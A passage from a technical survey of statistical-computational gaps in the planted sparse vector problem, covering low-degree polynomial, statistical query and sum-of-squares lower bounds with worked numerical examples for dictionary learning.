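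| Sum-of-squares (Barak and colleagues) | constant | ρd² | 1.7 million | 168,000 |
| Spectral method (Hopkins and colleagues) | constant | d² | 17 million | 17 million |
| Spectral method, sharper analysis (Mao and Wein) | constant | the larger of ρ²d² and d | 168,000 | 4,096 |

At ρ = 0.1, about 4,000 samples determine the planted vector, but the best efficient method in the table needs about 168,000. The ratio between these numbers is ρ²d, or about 41. Mao and Wein also prove a matching lower bound against low-degree polynomials, which suggests that the gap is real for Bernoulli–Gaussian vectors. (For exact ±1/√ρ entries without noise, lattice algorithms close it, as Ding and Hua explain.)

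At ρ = 0.01 there is no gap. Here ρ²d² is about 1,700, which is less than d, so the spectral method and the inefficient search both need N of order d. The gap appears only when ρ exceeds 1/√d, or 1/64.

The logarithmic factors could matter here because 0.01 is close to 1/64. Demanet and Hand's theorem requires ρ to be below a constant divided by √(d log N), and N to be at least about 32d. If the constant is 1 and N = 131,000, the limit on ρ is about 0.0045, so the theorem would not cover ρ = 0.01. Mao and Wein cite work by d'Orsi and colleagues that improves these logarithmic factors with semidefinite programming.

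The proven requirements may also be far higher than a method needs in practice. In simulations by Qu and colleagues, the alternating method succeeded with N proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors. This does not necessarily conflict with the conjectured barrier at ρ²d², because ρ²d² exceeds d only when d is above 1/ρ². At ρ = 0.1, a simulation would need d well above 100 to reveal the difference.

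### Whether the gap carries over to dictionaries

Spielman and colleagues reduce dictionary learning to a search for sparse vectors, so a good enough search algorithm would learn square dictionaries. A hardness proof requires a reduction in the opposite direction, which would turn a planted vector problem into samples from a full dictionary so that any algorithm for learning the dictionary would reveal v. None of the papers in the table gives such a reduction. Mao and Wein describe the planted problem as a subroutine of dictionary learning algorithms, but an efficient algorithm might not need it.

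Mao and Wein prove a reduction, but only within the planted model. It shows that estimating v is at least as hard as detecting that a planted vector exists. In a purely random subspace of small enough dimension, the absolute values of the entries of any vector of squared length N sum to close to 0.8N. The planted vector has a smaller sum, so an accurate estimate of v is enough to detect it.

The lower bound for finding one hidden sparse direction does not transfer to learning a full dictionary, even though an algorithm that finds all atoms also finds one, because the two problems have different data. The planted model is a square dictionary in which one atom has sparse coefficients and the other d − 1 have dense Gaussian ones. The lower bound would apply to an algorithm that found every sparsely used atom no matter how the others were used, because it would solve the planted problem. The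 usual guarantees for dictionary learning assume that all atoms have sparse coefficients, so they do not cover planted data. For full dictionaries, the planted model is an analogy that suggests where a gap might lie. The analogy is strongest for methods that search for one atom at a time and treat the rest as noise.

The algorithms for one sparse direction do not always carry over to a full dictionary either. Consider a square dictionary with perpendicular atoms and independent Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficients of variance 1, all with the same ρ. The calculation for M gives 3/ρ − 3 along every atom, so the expected matrix is a multiple of the identity. Its eigenvectors are arbitrary, so the spectral method gives no information about the atoms, however many samples it uses. Qu and colleagues report that their alternating method works in simulations on such dictionaries, where the subspace contains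 d sparse vectors, but their proof covers only subspaces with one.

The spectral method recovers some information when atoms are active at different rates. After rescaling to equal variance, an atom active in 10% of the samples has eigenvalue 27 and one active in 5% has eigenvalue 57, so the two separate. Atoms with equal rates remain mixed because the partial trace reduces the d² × d² matrix of fourth moments to a d × d matrix, discarding the moments needed to separate them.

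## Deriving a lower bound from low-degree polynomials

As evidence for a gap in the planted sparse vector problem, Mao and Wein prove that no low-degree polynomial in the data can detect the vector with far fewer than ρ²d² samples. Most of the proof is one explicit sum, and its first few terms already give the threshold.

The proof compares two distributions of the data Y, which consists of N samples in d dimensions. Under the noise distribution Q, every sample is a standard Gaussian vector. Under the planted distribution P, sample i is, as before, vᵢu plus Gaussian noise perpendicular to u, where the direction u is uniformly random and the coefficients vᵢ are Bernoulli–Gaussian.

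### The low-degree advantage

A test computes a number f(Y) and answers "planted" if the number is large. The low-degree advantage measures how well the best polynomial of degree at most D could do:

Adv = max E_P[f] / √E_Q[f²],

where E_P and E_Q are averages under the two distributions, and the maximum is over all polynomials f of degree at most D in the Nd entries of Y.

If f could be any function, the best choice would be the likelihood ratio L(Y), the probability density of Y under P divided by its density under Q. The average of f under P equals the average of L·f under Q, which behaves like an inner product between L and f. Among vectors of a fixed length, the one pointing in the direction of L has the largest inner product with L. When f must have degree at most D, the best choice is the projection of L onto the space of such polynomials, and the advantage is the length of that projection.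 The advantage is at least 1, because the constant polynomial f = 1 achieves 1.

Suppose the advantage is at most 2. Subtracting a constant from f does not affect its usefulness for testing, so let f have mean 0 under Q. Its mean under P is then at most √(Adv² − 1) ≤ √3 ≈ 1.7 times its standard deviation under Q. Wein says that f strongly separates P and Q if, as the problem grows, its standard deviations under both become negligible compared with the difference between its means. By Chebyshev's inequality, a threshold halfway between the means then gives the right answer with probability tending to 1. A bounded advantage rules out strong separation. Weak separation only requires the difference between the means to be at least a constant fraction of the standard deviations, but even this is impossible if the advantage tends to 1.

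The advantage does not account for the variance of f under P, so a large advantage does not prove that a test works. The mean of f under P may be high only because f takes very large values on rare occasions.

### Spectral methods and running time

Spectral methods compute eigenvalues, which are not polynomials in the data, but low-degree polynomials can imitate them. For a symmetric d × d matrix M, the trace of M²ʳ is the sum of the 2r-th powers of its eigenvalues. It lies between the largest of these powers and d times that power. Suppose that planting a vector doubles the largest absolute eigenvalue of a matrix with d = 4,096. Then 2r = 14 is enough to tell the two cases apart, because 2¹⁴ = 16,384 exceeds 4,096. The spectral method's matrix has entries of degree four in the data, so this trace has degree 56. The required power grows like log d, so polynomials of degree around log d cover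 a large class of spectral methods.

Mao and Wein use this to prove that, below the threshold, no polynomial-size matrix with bounded-degree entries can reliably reveal the planted vector through its largest eigenvalue. The theorem covers only tests whose error probability on pure noise is smaller than some fixed power of 1/N.

A polynomial of degree D in Nd variables has on the order of (Nd)ᴰ terms, so one can evaluate it in polynomial time if D is constant and its coefficients are easy to compute. Conversely, Wein informally states a heuristic that, for natural high-dimensional statistical problems, polynomials of logarithmic degree are at least as powerful as all polynomial-time algorithms. More generally, degree D should correspond to a running time of about eᴰ, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

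Planted clique fits this pattern. The low-degree lower bound holds up to degree roughly (log n)², and exhaustive search takes about n^(log n) = e^((log n)²) steps. But some high-degree polynomials are easy to compute. For example, the determinant of an n × n matrix has degree n, and Gaussian elimination computes it quickly. The heuristic assumes that such polynomials give no extra help in natural problems. It has known exceptions, which a later section examines.

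### Expanding in Hermite polynomials

To find the length of a projection, one needs a set of polynomials that are perpendicular to one another under Q. For a single Gaussian variable z, these are the Hermite polynomials:

- h₀ = 1
- h₁ = z
- h₂ = (z² − 1)/√2
- h₃ = (z³ − 3z)/√6
- h₄ = (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24

Each has a mean square of 1 when z is a standard Gaussian, and the product of any two different ones has mean 0.

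Let cⱼ be the average of hⱼ(vᵢ) over the distribution of the hidden coefficients. Then c₀ = 1, and if vᵢ were a standard Gaussian, every other cⱼ would be zero. If the first j − 1 moments of vᵢ match those of a standard Gaussian, cⱼ is the j-th moment of vᵢ minus that of the Gaussian, divided by √(j!).

If u were known, the likelihood ratio would be a product with one factor per sample, and each factor would depend only on the inner product u·yᵢ:

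L_u(Y) = ∏ᵢ Σⱼ cⱼhⱼ(u·yᵢ).

The actual L is the average of L_u over all directions. Its squared length is therefore the average inner product of L_u and L_u′, where u and u′ are two independent random directions. For a standard Gaussian sample y, the product hⱼ(u·y)hⱼ(u′·y) has mean (u·u′)ʲ, and products of Hermite polynomials of different degrees have mean 0. Multiplying everything out gives Mao and Wein's formula:

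Adv² = Σₜ E[(u·u′)ᵗ] · Σ c²ⱼ₁c²ⱼ₂ ⋯ c²ⱼ_N.

The first sum runs over degrees t from 0 to D, and the second over all ways of dividing t among the N samples, so that j₁ + … + j_N = t. The factors c² measure how far the coefficients are from Gaussian. The overlap u·u′ appears because the test cannot depend on u. Two random directions in d dimensions have an overlap of about 1/√d, so its powers shrink quickly as the exponent grows. The fourth power averages 3/(d(d + 2)) and the sixth 15/(d(d + 2)(d + 4)), while odd powers average zero.

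L does not exist for a Bernoulli–Gaussian vector. Most coefficients are exactly zero, so most samples lie in the hyperplane perpendicular to u, and when there are many samples, the probability under Q that most of them lie in one hyperplane is zero. But the formula uses only the first D moments of the coefficients, so Mao and Wein approximate the coefficient distribution with smooth distributions whose first D moments converge to the same values.

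### The fourth-degree term

For Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficients, c₁, c₂ and c₃ are zero, and so is cⱼ for every odd j. The fourth moment is 3/ρ, which gives

c₄² = (3/8)(1/ρ − 1)².

A term of degree four must therefore put all four degrees on one sample, and there are N samples to choose from. The total contribution of degree four is

N · 3/(d(d + 2)) · (3/8)(1/ρ − 1)² ≈ (9/8) · N/(ρ²d²),

where the approximation holds for small ρ and large d. It is small when N is well below ρ²d² and large when N is well above it. For d = 4,096 and ρ = 0.1, the exact expression reaches 1 at about 184,000 samples, compared with ρ²d² = 168,000.

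The same number follows from a simpler calculation. Averaging h₄(u·y) over all directions u gives a multiple of

(‖y‖² − d − 2)² − 2(d + 2),

so the best polynomial of degree four depends only on the lengths of the samples. It tests whether their squared lengths vary more than they should. Under Q, the variance of the squared length is 2d, or 8,192. The planted vector adds 3/ρ − 3 = 27 to this variance. An estimate of the variance from N samples has a typical error of about 8,192·√(2/N), which falls to 27 at about 184,000 samples. This test can detect the planted vector but gives no information about u.

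### Higher degrees and the condition on ρ

If six degrees fall on one sample, the contribution is about 4.7N/(ρ⁴d³), and its ratio to the fourth-degree contribution is of order 1/(ρ²d). For ρ = 0.1 and d = 4,096, the exact ratio is 0.065. For ρ = 0.01 and the same d, it is 9.8, so the sixth-degree term is larger, and the eighth-degree term is larger still. High powers of a sample's length detect individual samples that are unusually long, and when ρ is well below 1/√d, a single active atom makes a sample noticeably longer.

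The factor ρ²d is also the ratio of the threshold ρ²d² to the roughly d samples that determine the planted vector. There is a gap when this ratio exceeds 1, which happens for ρ above 1/√d. The fourth-degree term is then larger than the single-sample terms of moderately higher degree, so raising the degree adds little.

From degree eight on, a term can also split its degree among several samples. Terms with degree four in each of two samples contribute about 7.4T², where T = N/(ρ²d²). With m such samples, the contribution grows roughly like (2.2mT)ᵐ, so it stays small only while the total degree D = 4m is below the order of 1/T. Ruling out polynomials of logarithmic degree therefore requires N to be smaller than ρ²d² by at least a logarithmic factor.

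With d = 4,096, ρ = 0.1 and only 4,096 samples, degrees four, six and eight contribute 0.022, 0.0014 and 0.0031 to the squared advantage, bringing it to about 1.027. The best polynomial of degree up to eight barely improves on guessing, because its means under P and Q differ by only 0.16 standard deviations. With a million samples, the difference is 2.3 standard deviations at degree four alone.

### The theorem and its conditions

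Mao and Wein's theorem concerns a Bernoulli–Gaussian vector with known ρ, a uniformly random direction u and N ≥ d. For any constant C₁, there is a constant C₂ such that if

ρd ≥ √N · (log N)^C₂,

then the advantage is at most 2 for every degree D up to (log N)^C₁. Apart from logarithmic factors, this condition is N ≤ ρ²d², as in the calculation above. Because N is at least d, the condition can hold only if ρ is larger than 1/√d by a logarithmic factor. In the other direction, the spectral test succeeds when N is well above both ρ²d² and d and ρ stays away from 1, so the two results meet up to logarithmic factors. When d is larger than N, the threshold is still unknown.

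The constants in the proof are too large for the theorem to give a useful bound on data of realistic size. Mao and Wein bound the contribution of degree t by 2(t¹²N/(ρ²d²))^(t/4). At t = 8, the factor t¹² is about 6.9 × 10¹⁰, so for d = 4,096 and ρ = 0.1 the bound is small only when N is less than one. For a particular dataset, evaluating the exact formula up to a chosen degree is more informative.

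d'Orsi and colleagues had proved a similar bound for a particular planted vector, but only for multilinear polynomials, in which no variable has an exponent above 1. As the length test uses fourth powers of single entries, it isn't multilinear. Including all polynomials is also what lets Mao and Wein draw conclusions about spectral methods. Ding and Hua use the close relationship between low-degree and statistical query bounds to prove a matching bound for statistical queries, with coefficients that take the values 0 and ±1/√ρ.

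### When more moments match

The calculation extends to any hidden distribution whose first q − 1 moments match those of a standard Gaussian. Let λ be the absolute difference between the q-th moments. If q is even, the leading term puts all q degrees on one sample and is of order Nλ²/d^(q/2). If q is odd, this term vanishes because odd powers of the overlap average to zero. The leading term then uses two samples with q degrees each and is of order (Nλ²)²/d^q. In both cases the threshold is

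Nλ² ≈ d^(q/2).

For q = 2, this threshold is about d, roughly the number of samples needed to determine u, so there is no gap. Each additional matching moment multiplies the threshold by √d, while the statistical limit stays at about d.

*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Tensor PCA and Related Problems via Communication Complexity* (Dudeja and Hsu, 2022) describes the resulting three phases. When Nλ² is well below d, no method can find u. When it is between d and d^(q/2), an inefficient estimator works but low-degree polynomials fail. When it is above d^(q/2), a generalisation of the spectral method succeeds for even q. Dudeja and Hsu assume that λ is at most a constant and that the hidden distribution has a density. A Bernoulli–Gaussian vector with ρ = 0.1 satisfies neither assumption, because its λ is 27 and most of its entries are exactly zero. It therefore needs Mao and Wein's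 separate theorem. For sum-of-squares programs, *Sum-of-squares lower bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) proves a lower bound of almost d^(q/2) samples under its own conditions on the hidden distribution.

The three-valued Bernoulli–Rademacher vector with ρ = 1/3, whose fourth moment matches the Gaussian value, shows what extra matching moments can do. Its entries are −√3, 0 and √3. The fifth moment is zero by symmetry. The sixth is 27 × 1/3 = 9, whereas a Gaussian has 15. So q = 6, λ = 6 and c₆² = 36/720 = 0.05. The leading term is

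N · 15/(d(d + 2)(d + 4)) · 0.05 ≈ 0.75N/d³.

For d = 4,096, this reaches 1 at about 9.2 × 10¹⁰ samples. The d³ scaling matches the number of samples that Dudeja and Hsu's sixth-moment method needs, up to logarithmic factors.

The problem is this hard for very few values of ρ. If ρ is slightly different from 1/3, the fourth moment differs slightly from 3 and can again reveal u. At ρ = 0.3, the fourth-degree term reaches 1 at about 1.2 billion samples. For d = 4,096, the fourth moment becomes less useful than the sixth only when ρ is within about 0.004 of 1/3.

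These thresholds apply to the three-valued vector only with noise, because without it lattice algorithms can exploit the vector's exact values. Adding Gaussian noise of variance 1 and rescaling the total variance to 1 multiplies each cⱼ by 2^(−j/2). The moments that matched before still match. At ρ = 1/3, c₆² falls by a factor of 64, and the required number of samples rises to about 5.9 × 10¹².

Dudeja and Hsu also prove a lower bound, independent of polynomial degree, for any algorithm that makes a limited number of passes over the data and stores a limited number of bits. For q = 4, such an algorithm does no better than a random guess if the product of Nλ², the number of passes and the number of stored bits is well below d³. The spectral method reaches this limit up to logarithmic factors, with Nλ² of order d² and roughly d bits of memory. But the theorem requires λ to shrink faster than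 d⁻⁶, so it only covers extremely weak signals.

### From detection to recovery

The advantage concerns detection, but someone who wants a dictionary needs recovery. Mao and Wein connect the two by turning any accurate estimate v̂ of the planted vector into a test, which computes

‖v̂‖₁/‖v̂‖,

the sum of the absolute entries of v̂ divided by its length. By the estimates given earlier, this ratio is about 0.80√N for every vector in a random subspace of small dimension, and about 0.25√N for a planted vector with ρ = 0.1. The test answers "planted" if the ratio differs from 0.80√N by more than a small constant times √N.

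The estimate doesn't have to be very good. If v̂ differs from v by 20% of v's length, the sum of v̂'s absolute entries is at most (0.25 + 0.20)√N times the length of v, and v̂ is at least 80% as long as v. The ratio of that sum to the length of v̂ is then at most 0.57√N, clearly below 0.80√N. At ρ = 0.1 and with N much larger than d, the argument works for errors up to about 30%, or an angle of about 17° between the estimated direction and u.

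The theorem requires ρ to be well above 1/N and bounded away from 1, and N to be at least a constant times d. If d were close to N, even a random subspace could contain vectors with an unusually small ratio. The estimate must also lie in the given subspace, so we project v̂ onto it, which can only bring v̂ closer to v. If v̂ is accurate enough with probability 1 − δ, the test's total error probability is at most δ plus a term that shrinks faster than any power of 1/N.

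If no polynomial-time algorithm can detect the planted vector, then none can estimate it accurately. But the low-degree theorem does not prove that every polynomial-time algorithm fails at detection, and Mao and Wein note that their results do not formally rule out even low-degree estimators. Computing the ratio requires absolute values, so applying this test to a polynomial estimator does not give a low-degree polynomial. Proving that low-degree estimation fails requires a different calculation, which directly bounds the mean squared error of polynomial estimators.

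### Polynomials that separate without a gap in means

A bounded advantage does not even rule out every test that compares a low-degree polynomial with a threshold. A polynomial could be positive on 99% of planted datasets and negative on 99% of noise datasets, yet take values so large on the rest that its standard deviations exceed the difference between its means. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, construct pairs of distributions that a threshold test can distinguish even though no polynomial satisfies the condition on means and variances.

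The paper also proves the first lower bound against all such threshold tests. Suppose m is even and the first m moments of the hidden distribution match those of a Gaussian. If N is below d^(m/4) by some small power of d, then for any polynomial whose degree is at most a small power of d, the test's probabilities of answering "planted" under P and Q differ by at most 0.11. The exponent m/4 is about half the one that the low-degree advantage gives.

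This weaker exponent is unavoidable in general. For some hidden distributions, Diakonikolas and colleagues give a threshold test of degree about log d that works with roughly d^(m/4) samples, even though about d^(m/2) would be necessary according to the bounds based on means and variances. They leave open whether the larger exponent holds for better-behaved distributions, such as those with a bounded chi-squared distance from a Gaussian.

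For the sparse vectors considered here, the theorem gives no evidence of a gap. A Bernoulli–Gaussian vector matches three moments, so m = 2 and the bound is below √d samples. The three-valued vector at ρ = 1/3 matches five, so m = 4 and the bound is just below d. Since about d samples are necessary in any case, the theorem implies a gap only when at least six moments match.

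## Lower bounds from statistical queries and sum-of-squares

A statistical query (SQ) algorithm works with averages instead of samples. It picks a function of a single sample, and an oracle returns the function's average over the data distribution, possibly with a small error. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) states that the model captures spectral methods, moment and tensor methods, and local search. Unlike a low-degree polynomial, a query can be an arbitrarily complicated function, but it can't combine several samples.

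### The VSTAT oracle

Ding and Hua use an oracle called VSTAT(N). A query is a function φ with values between 0 and 1. If its true average is a, the oracle's answer may be off by as much as the larger of

1/N and √(a(1 − a)/N).

This is roughly the error of an average over N random samples. For N = 10,000, the permitted error is 0.005 when a = 0.5 and about 0.001 when a = 0.01. Unlike in real sampling, an adversary chooses the errors, so an algorithm cannot rely on them to cancel out.

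The length test from the previous section needs only one query, for the average of (‖y‖² − d)², capped at some large value and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Statistical query lower bounds use the number of queries as a proxy for running time and N as a proxy for the number of samples. Brennan, Bresler and colleagues (2021) point out in *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent* that the model is too strong in that a query may take exponential time to compute, and too weak in that no query can compare two samples.

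### Why matching moments defeats queries

*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) gives a general method for proving SQ lower bounds. The method applies to NGCA when the coefficient along the hidden direction u has a distribution A whose first q − 1 moments match those of a standard Gaussian.

Suppose the oracle answers every query with the average of φ on pure Gaussian data. This answer contains no information about u, and it is allowed as long as the true average is within the permitted error. A query therefore helps only if u is one of the directions for which the two averages differ by more than that error. The proof shows that each query has very few such directions.

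Let L_u be the density of one planted sample divided by the Gaussian density. The difference between the two averages is the inner product of φ with L_u − 1, where an inner product means the average of the product under Gaussian data. For two directions u and u′, the Hermite calculation gives

⟨L_u − 1, L_u′ − 1⟩ = Σ cⱼ²(u·u′)ʲ,

and the sum starts at j = q because the lower moments match. Since u·u′ is typically about 1/√d, the leading term is of order d^(−q/2). The functions L_u − 1 are thus almost perpendicular to each other. A bounded φ cannot have a large inner product with many of them, just as a unit vector cannot lie close to many coordinate axes at once.

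A high-dimensional space can contain many directions with small overlaps. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, 50,000 random directions will most likely all have overlaps below 0.1 with one another. With q = 4, the leading term then contains a factor of at most 0.1⁴, or 0.0001.

### Statistical dimension

Statistical dimension converts these small inner products into a lower bound on the number of queries. For u and u′ drawn independently at random, their correlation is the absolute value of the inner product above. The statistical dimension SDA(N) is the largest whole number s for which the average correlation, conditional on any event of probability at least 1/s², is at most 1/N. It is enough to check the fraction 1/s² of pairs with the largest correlations. An SQ algorithm that detects the planted direction with probability 1 − δ needs at least (1 − δ) · SDA(N) queries to VSTAT(N/3).

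For example, take d = 4,096 and a hidden coefficient with values 0 and ±1/√ρ at ρ = 0.1. Its fourth moment is 10, so c₄² = (10 − 3)²/24, or about 2.04. The average correlation over all pairs is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, which equals 1/N when N is about 2.7 million. For larger N, the method gives no lower bound. For N = 4,096, the overlaps are close enough to Gaussian to evaluate the definition directly, and the statistical dimension is roughly 130,000. For N = 154,000, it is 6.

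### Ding and Hua's bound for the planted sparse vector

Ding and Hua prove a general bound for this three-valued coefficient. If

ρ²d^1.99 ≤ N ≤ ρ²d²/polylog(d),

where polylog(d) is some power of log d, then

SDA(N) ≥ exp((ρ²d²/(N · polylog(d)))^0.1).

They conclude that detection takes at least about exp(d^0.001) queries when N = ρ²d^1.99 and ρ is at least d^(−0.499). The bound also holds for smaller N, since the oracle is then less accurate. It grows faster than any polynomial in d, so no SQ algorithm with polynomially many queries succeeds.

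The bound is nearly vacuous at realistic sizes. For d = 4,096, exp(d^0.001) is about 2.7 queries, and it reaches a million only when d is about 10¹¹⁴⁰. The permitted range of N is also empty at this d, because its lower end is only 8% below ρ²d² while its upper end is below ρ²d² by a factor of a power of log d. Even if that power is 1, the range stays empty until d exceeds about 10²⁸¹.

This weakness comes partly from the problem itself and partly from the proof. The direct calculation gave 6 queries at N = 154,000 (ρ²d^1.99 for this example), so the statistical dimension is small there. With 4,096 samples it gave 130,000 queries, far more than the theorem guarantees. Ding and Hua's result is evidence about how the difficulty grows with d, but the direct calculation is more useful for a particular dataset.

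### Removing the chi-squared condition

The theorem by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart also requires the chi-squared distance between A and the standard Gaussian to be finite. This distance is the integral of A(x)²/G(x), minus 1, where G is the Gaussian density. It equals the sum of cⱼ² over all j ≥ 1, so the correlation of two directions is at most |u·u′|^q times the chi-squared distance. If that distance is bounded, SQ algorithms need N of about d^(q/2).

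A distribution that takes any single value with positive probability has infinite chi-squared distance from the Gaussian. Sparse coefficients are exactly zero with positive probability, so the theorem gives no bound for them. In 2024, Diakonikolas and colleagues removed the requirement that this distance be finite. They prove that if A matches the first r moments of the Gaussian, where r is even, any SQ algorithm needs either 2^(d^c) queries, for some constant c > 0, or a query with error at most about d^(−r/4). Their proof shows that for any bounded query, the planted and Gaussian averages are close for almost every u, which avoids using correlations that may be infinite.

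An average over N samples usually has an error of about 1/√N, so an error of d^(−r/4) corresponds to N ≈ d^(r/2). A Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficient matches three moments, which only counts as r = 2. The resulting bound, N ≈ d, is no more than the number of samples needed anyway, so the sparse problem still needs a calculation like Ding and Hua's.

No choice of nonzero values would make a sparse atom match many more Gaussian moments. If a coefficient has mean 0 and variance 1 and is nonzero with probability ρ, the average square of its nonzero values is 1/ρ, so its fourth moment is at least ρ · (1/ρ)² = 1/ρ. This exceeds the Gaussian value of 3 when ρ is below 1/3. So q is at most 4 for any atom active in less than a third of the samples, and the very large sample requirements that NGCA can have for high q do not apply. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that it is hard to detect whether a fraction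 α of the samples lies in a hidden hyperplane, as happens when an atom is inactive in those samples. But they state that result for α below 1/2, which means the atom is active in more than half the samples.

### How SQ and low-degree bounds are related

Ding and Hua's threshold is the same as Mao and Wein's for low-degree polynomials, and Brennan and colleagues explain why. Let ℓ be an even number. They prove, under a condition described below, that:

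- If fewer than about 2^(ℓ/2) queries to VSTAT(N/3) solve a detection problem, then some polynomial of degree at most ℓ² in 4Nℓ samples also distinguishes the two cases, in the sense that its means differ by more than its standard deviation on pure noise.
- If a polynomial of degree ℓ in N samples distinguishes the cases in this sense, then for some N′ ≤ N, the statistical dimension SDA(N′) is at most (2N/N′)^O(ℓ).

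The second result means only that statistical dimension can't give a strong lower bound where a low-degree polynomial works. It does not produce an SQ algorithm.

Planted clique shows why a condition is necessary. Its input graph is a single sample, so one query can test whether the graph contains a clique of size s. This query solves the problem for any s well above log n, while polynomials of degree below (log n)² fail for s well below √n. Computing the query would take more than polynomial time, but the SQ model does not count that time. Brennan and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that functions of ℓ samples with degree above ℓ in every sample give almost no advantage.

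Noise usually ensures this, because it affects high-degree functions most. If every coordinate of the data is replaced by fresh noise with probability η, the advantage of these functions is multiplied by (1 − η)^(ℓ²). The resulting equivalence is loose, though. If the functions had an advantage of at most 1 before the noise, ℓ has to be about 66 for N = 1 million and η = 0.1. An SQ algorithm then corresponds to a polynomial of degree up to 4,356 with 264 times as many samples.

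For problems that meet the condition, an SQ bound that agrees with a low-degree bound adds little independent evidence of hardness.

### Pseudo-expectations

Sum-of-squares (SoS) programs are convex relaxations that search for a proof that a system of polynomial equations has no solution. Neither SQ nor low-degree bounds cover them in general.

A small example is the question of whether three numbers x₁, x₂ and x₃, each +1 or −1, can add up to 0. They can't, because their sum is odd. An SoS program looks for averages that a distribution over solutions might have. At degree 2 it only considers averages of polynomials of degree up to 2, and it finds

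Ẽ[xᵢ] = 0, Ẽ[xᵢ²] = 1 and Ẽ[xᵢxⱼ] = −1/2 for i ≠ j.

With these values, Ẽ[(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)²] = 3 − 3 = 0, as if the sum were always zero. The square of any other linear polynomial gets a value of at least 0, so the values satisfy the degree-2 conditions. But no actual distribution over signs has these averages. For real signs, s = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ is always 3 or −1, so its average is at least −1, whereas Ẽ[s] = −3/2.

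The contradiction appears at degree 4. For real signs, 1 + s = (1 + s)²/4. The right-hand side is a square of degree 4, so its average can't be negative, and Ẽ[s] must be at least −1. No consistent assignment remains, which proves that the three signs cannot add up to 0.

A degree-D pseudo-expectation assigns a number to every polynomial of degree at most D in the unknowns. It must be linear, assign 1 to the constant 1, be consistent with the equations, and never assign a negative number to a square. With d unknowns, a semidefinite program can search for one in time d^O(D). If none exists, the equations have no solution. The equations may also have no solution when a pseudo-expectation exists, but the degree-D program can't be used to prove it.

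In NGCA, the unknowns are the entries of u. *Sum-of-squares lower bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* restricts them to ±1/√d, which strengthens the lower bound because the program has fewer candidates to rule out. The other constraints require each Hermite polynomial of degree up to D to have an average over the numbers u·yᵢ that is within about 1/√N of its average under A.

To prove a lower bound, one constructs a pseudo-expectation Ẽ for data that are pure noise. The standard construction, pseudo-calibration, makes each value of Ẽ a low-degree polynomial in the data, chosen so that low-degree tests cannot distinguish these values from those a real planted direction would give. Most of the proof consists of showing that Ẽ never assigns a negative value to a square.

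### From affine planes to general hidden distributions

*Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Sherrington-Kirkpatrick via Planted Affine Planes* (Ghosh, Jeronimo and colleagues, 2020) studies the case where the hidden coefficient is always +1 or −1. All samples then lie on two parallel hyperplanes at equal distances from the origin. Given N random Gaussian vectors, the task is to prove that no such pair of hyperplanes contains them all.

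Such a pair almost surely doesn't exist once N ≥ d + 1. Each choice of signs for the first d samples determines u, and the next sample fits any of these finitely many directions with probability zero. Yet Ghosh and colleagues prove that for N ≤ d^(3/2−ε), SoS programs of degree up to a small power of d fail to rule out u. For d = 4,096, almost surely no u fits 4,097 or more samples, while d^(3/2) is about 262,000.

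A ±1 coefficient has fourth moment 1, so q = 4, and a spectral method works when N is well above d². That left a range between d^(3/2) and d² without an SoS bound. *Sum-of-squares lower bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* closes it for a broad class of hidden distributions. If the first q − 1 moments match, then with fewer than

d^((1−ε)q/2)

samples, SoS programs of degree o(√(ε log d / log log d)) almost always fail to rule out a hidden direction. For q = 4, this bound is just below d². The permitted degree grows very slowly with d, but it does exceed any constant, so the theorem covers all SoS programs of fixed degree. Since the proof uses pseudo-calibration, it also implies the corresponding low-degree bound.

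The theorem has two further conditions. The first limits how fast the Hermite averages of A grow, which excludes sparse coefficients whose ρ shrinks like a power of 1/d. The second requires that no low-degree polynomial be almost zero under A unless it is also small under the Gaussian. Coefficients with only a few possible values violate the second condition. For example, x² − 1 is always zero when the coefficient is ±1. Ghosh and colleagues rely on this property in their proof, so their theorem remains the relevant one for ±1 vectors. A Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficient with a fixed ρ, such as 0.1, satisfies both conditions of the 2024 theorem.

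Like Ding and Hua's theorem, the 2024 result is purely asymptotic. One of its formal requirements fails for every d below 10²⁸⁰⁰⁰, even at the lowest degree.

### Failing to certify is not failing to recover

These SoS theorems concern certification. They show that, given samples of pure noise, the program fails to prove that no hidden direction exists. A dictionary learning algorithm does not need to prove this.

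The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick problem, which motivated Ghosh and colleagues, illustrates the difference. Given a random symmetric n × n matrix W, the goal is to find a vector x of signs that maximises xᵀWx. The maximum is about 1.53 · n^(3/2), while the largest eigenvalue of W gives an upper bound of about 2 · n^(3/2). An algorithm by Montanari finds signs that come within any fixed percentage of the maximum in time of order n², assuming a widely believed conjecture from physics. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SoS programs, even at a degree that is a small power of n, can't certify any bound noticeably below 2 · n^(3/2). A nearly optimal solution is therefore easy to find, even though SoS programs of this degree can't certify that it is nearly optimal.

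An SoS program that fails to certify may still help find the answer. Ghosh and colleagues mention instances of the maximum cut problem where the program overestimates the optimum, but rounding its output gives an almost optimal cut. They leave open whether some rounding method does the same for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick problem.

For the planted sparse vector, the case that recovery is hard rests mainly on the SQ and low-degree bounds for detection.

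### Polynomial threshold tests

As the previous section noted, a threshold test can succeed where no polynomial separates the means. Diakonikolas and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in their 2025 paper. Under one hypothesis, a sample is 0 with probability 99% and a standard Gaussian otherwise. Under the other, a small number such as 0.001 replaces the value 0. Checking whether the sample exceeds 0.0005 gives the right answer at least 99% of the time. But the means differ by only about 1% of a standard deviation, because the rare Gaussian values account for nearly all the variance. If the small number is tiny enough, no polynomial of a given degree does much better by that measure.

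The proof of their lower bound against all low-degree threshold tests replaces Gaussian samples with planted ones, one at a time, and shows that each replacement barely changes the probability that the test outputs "planted". It first smooths the jump at the threshold and then expands the smoothed function along u. The first terms cancel because the moments match, and the later ones are small because a polynomial usually changes little along a random direction.

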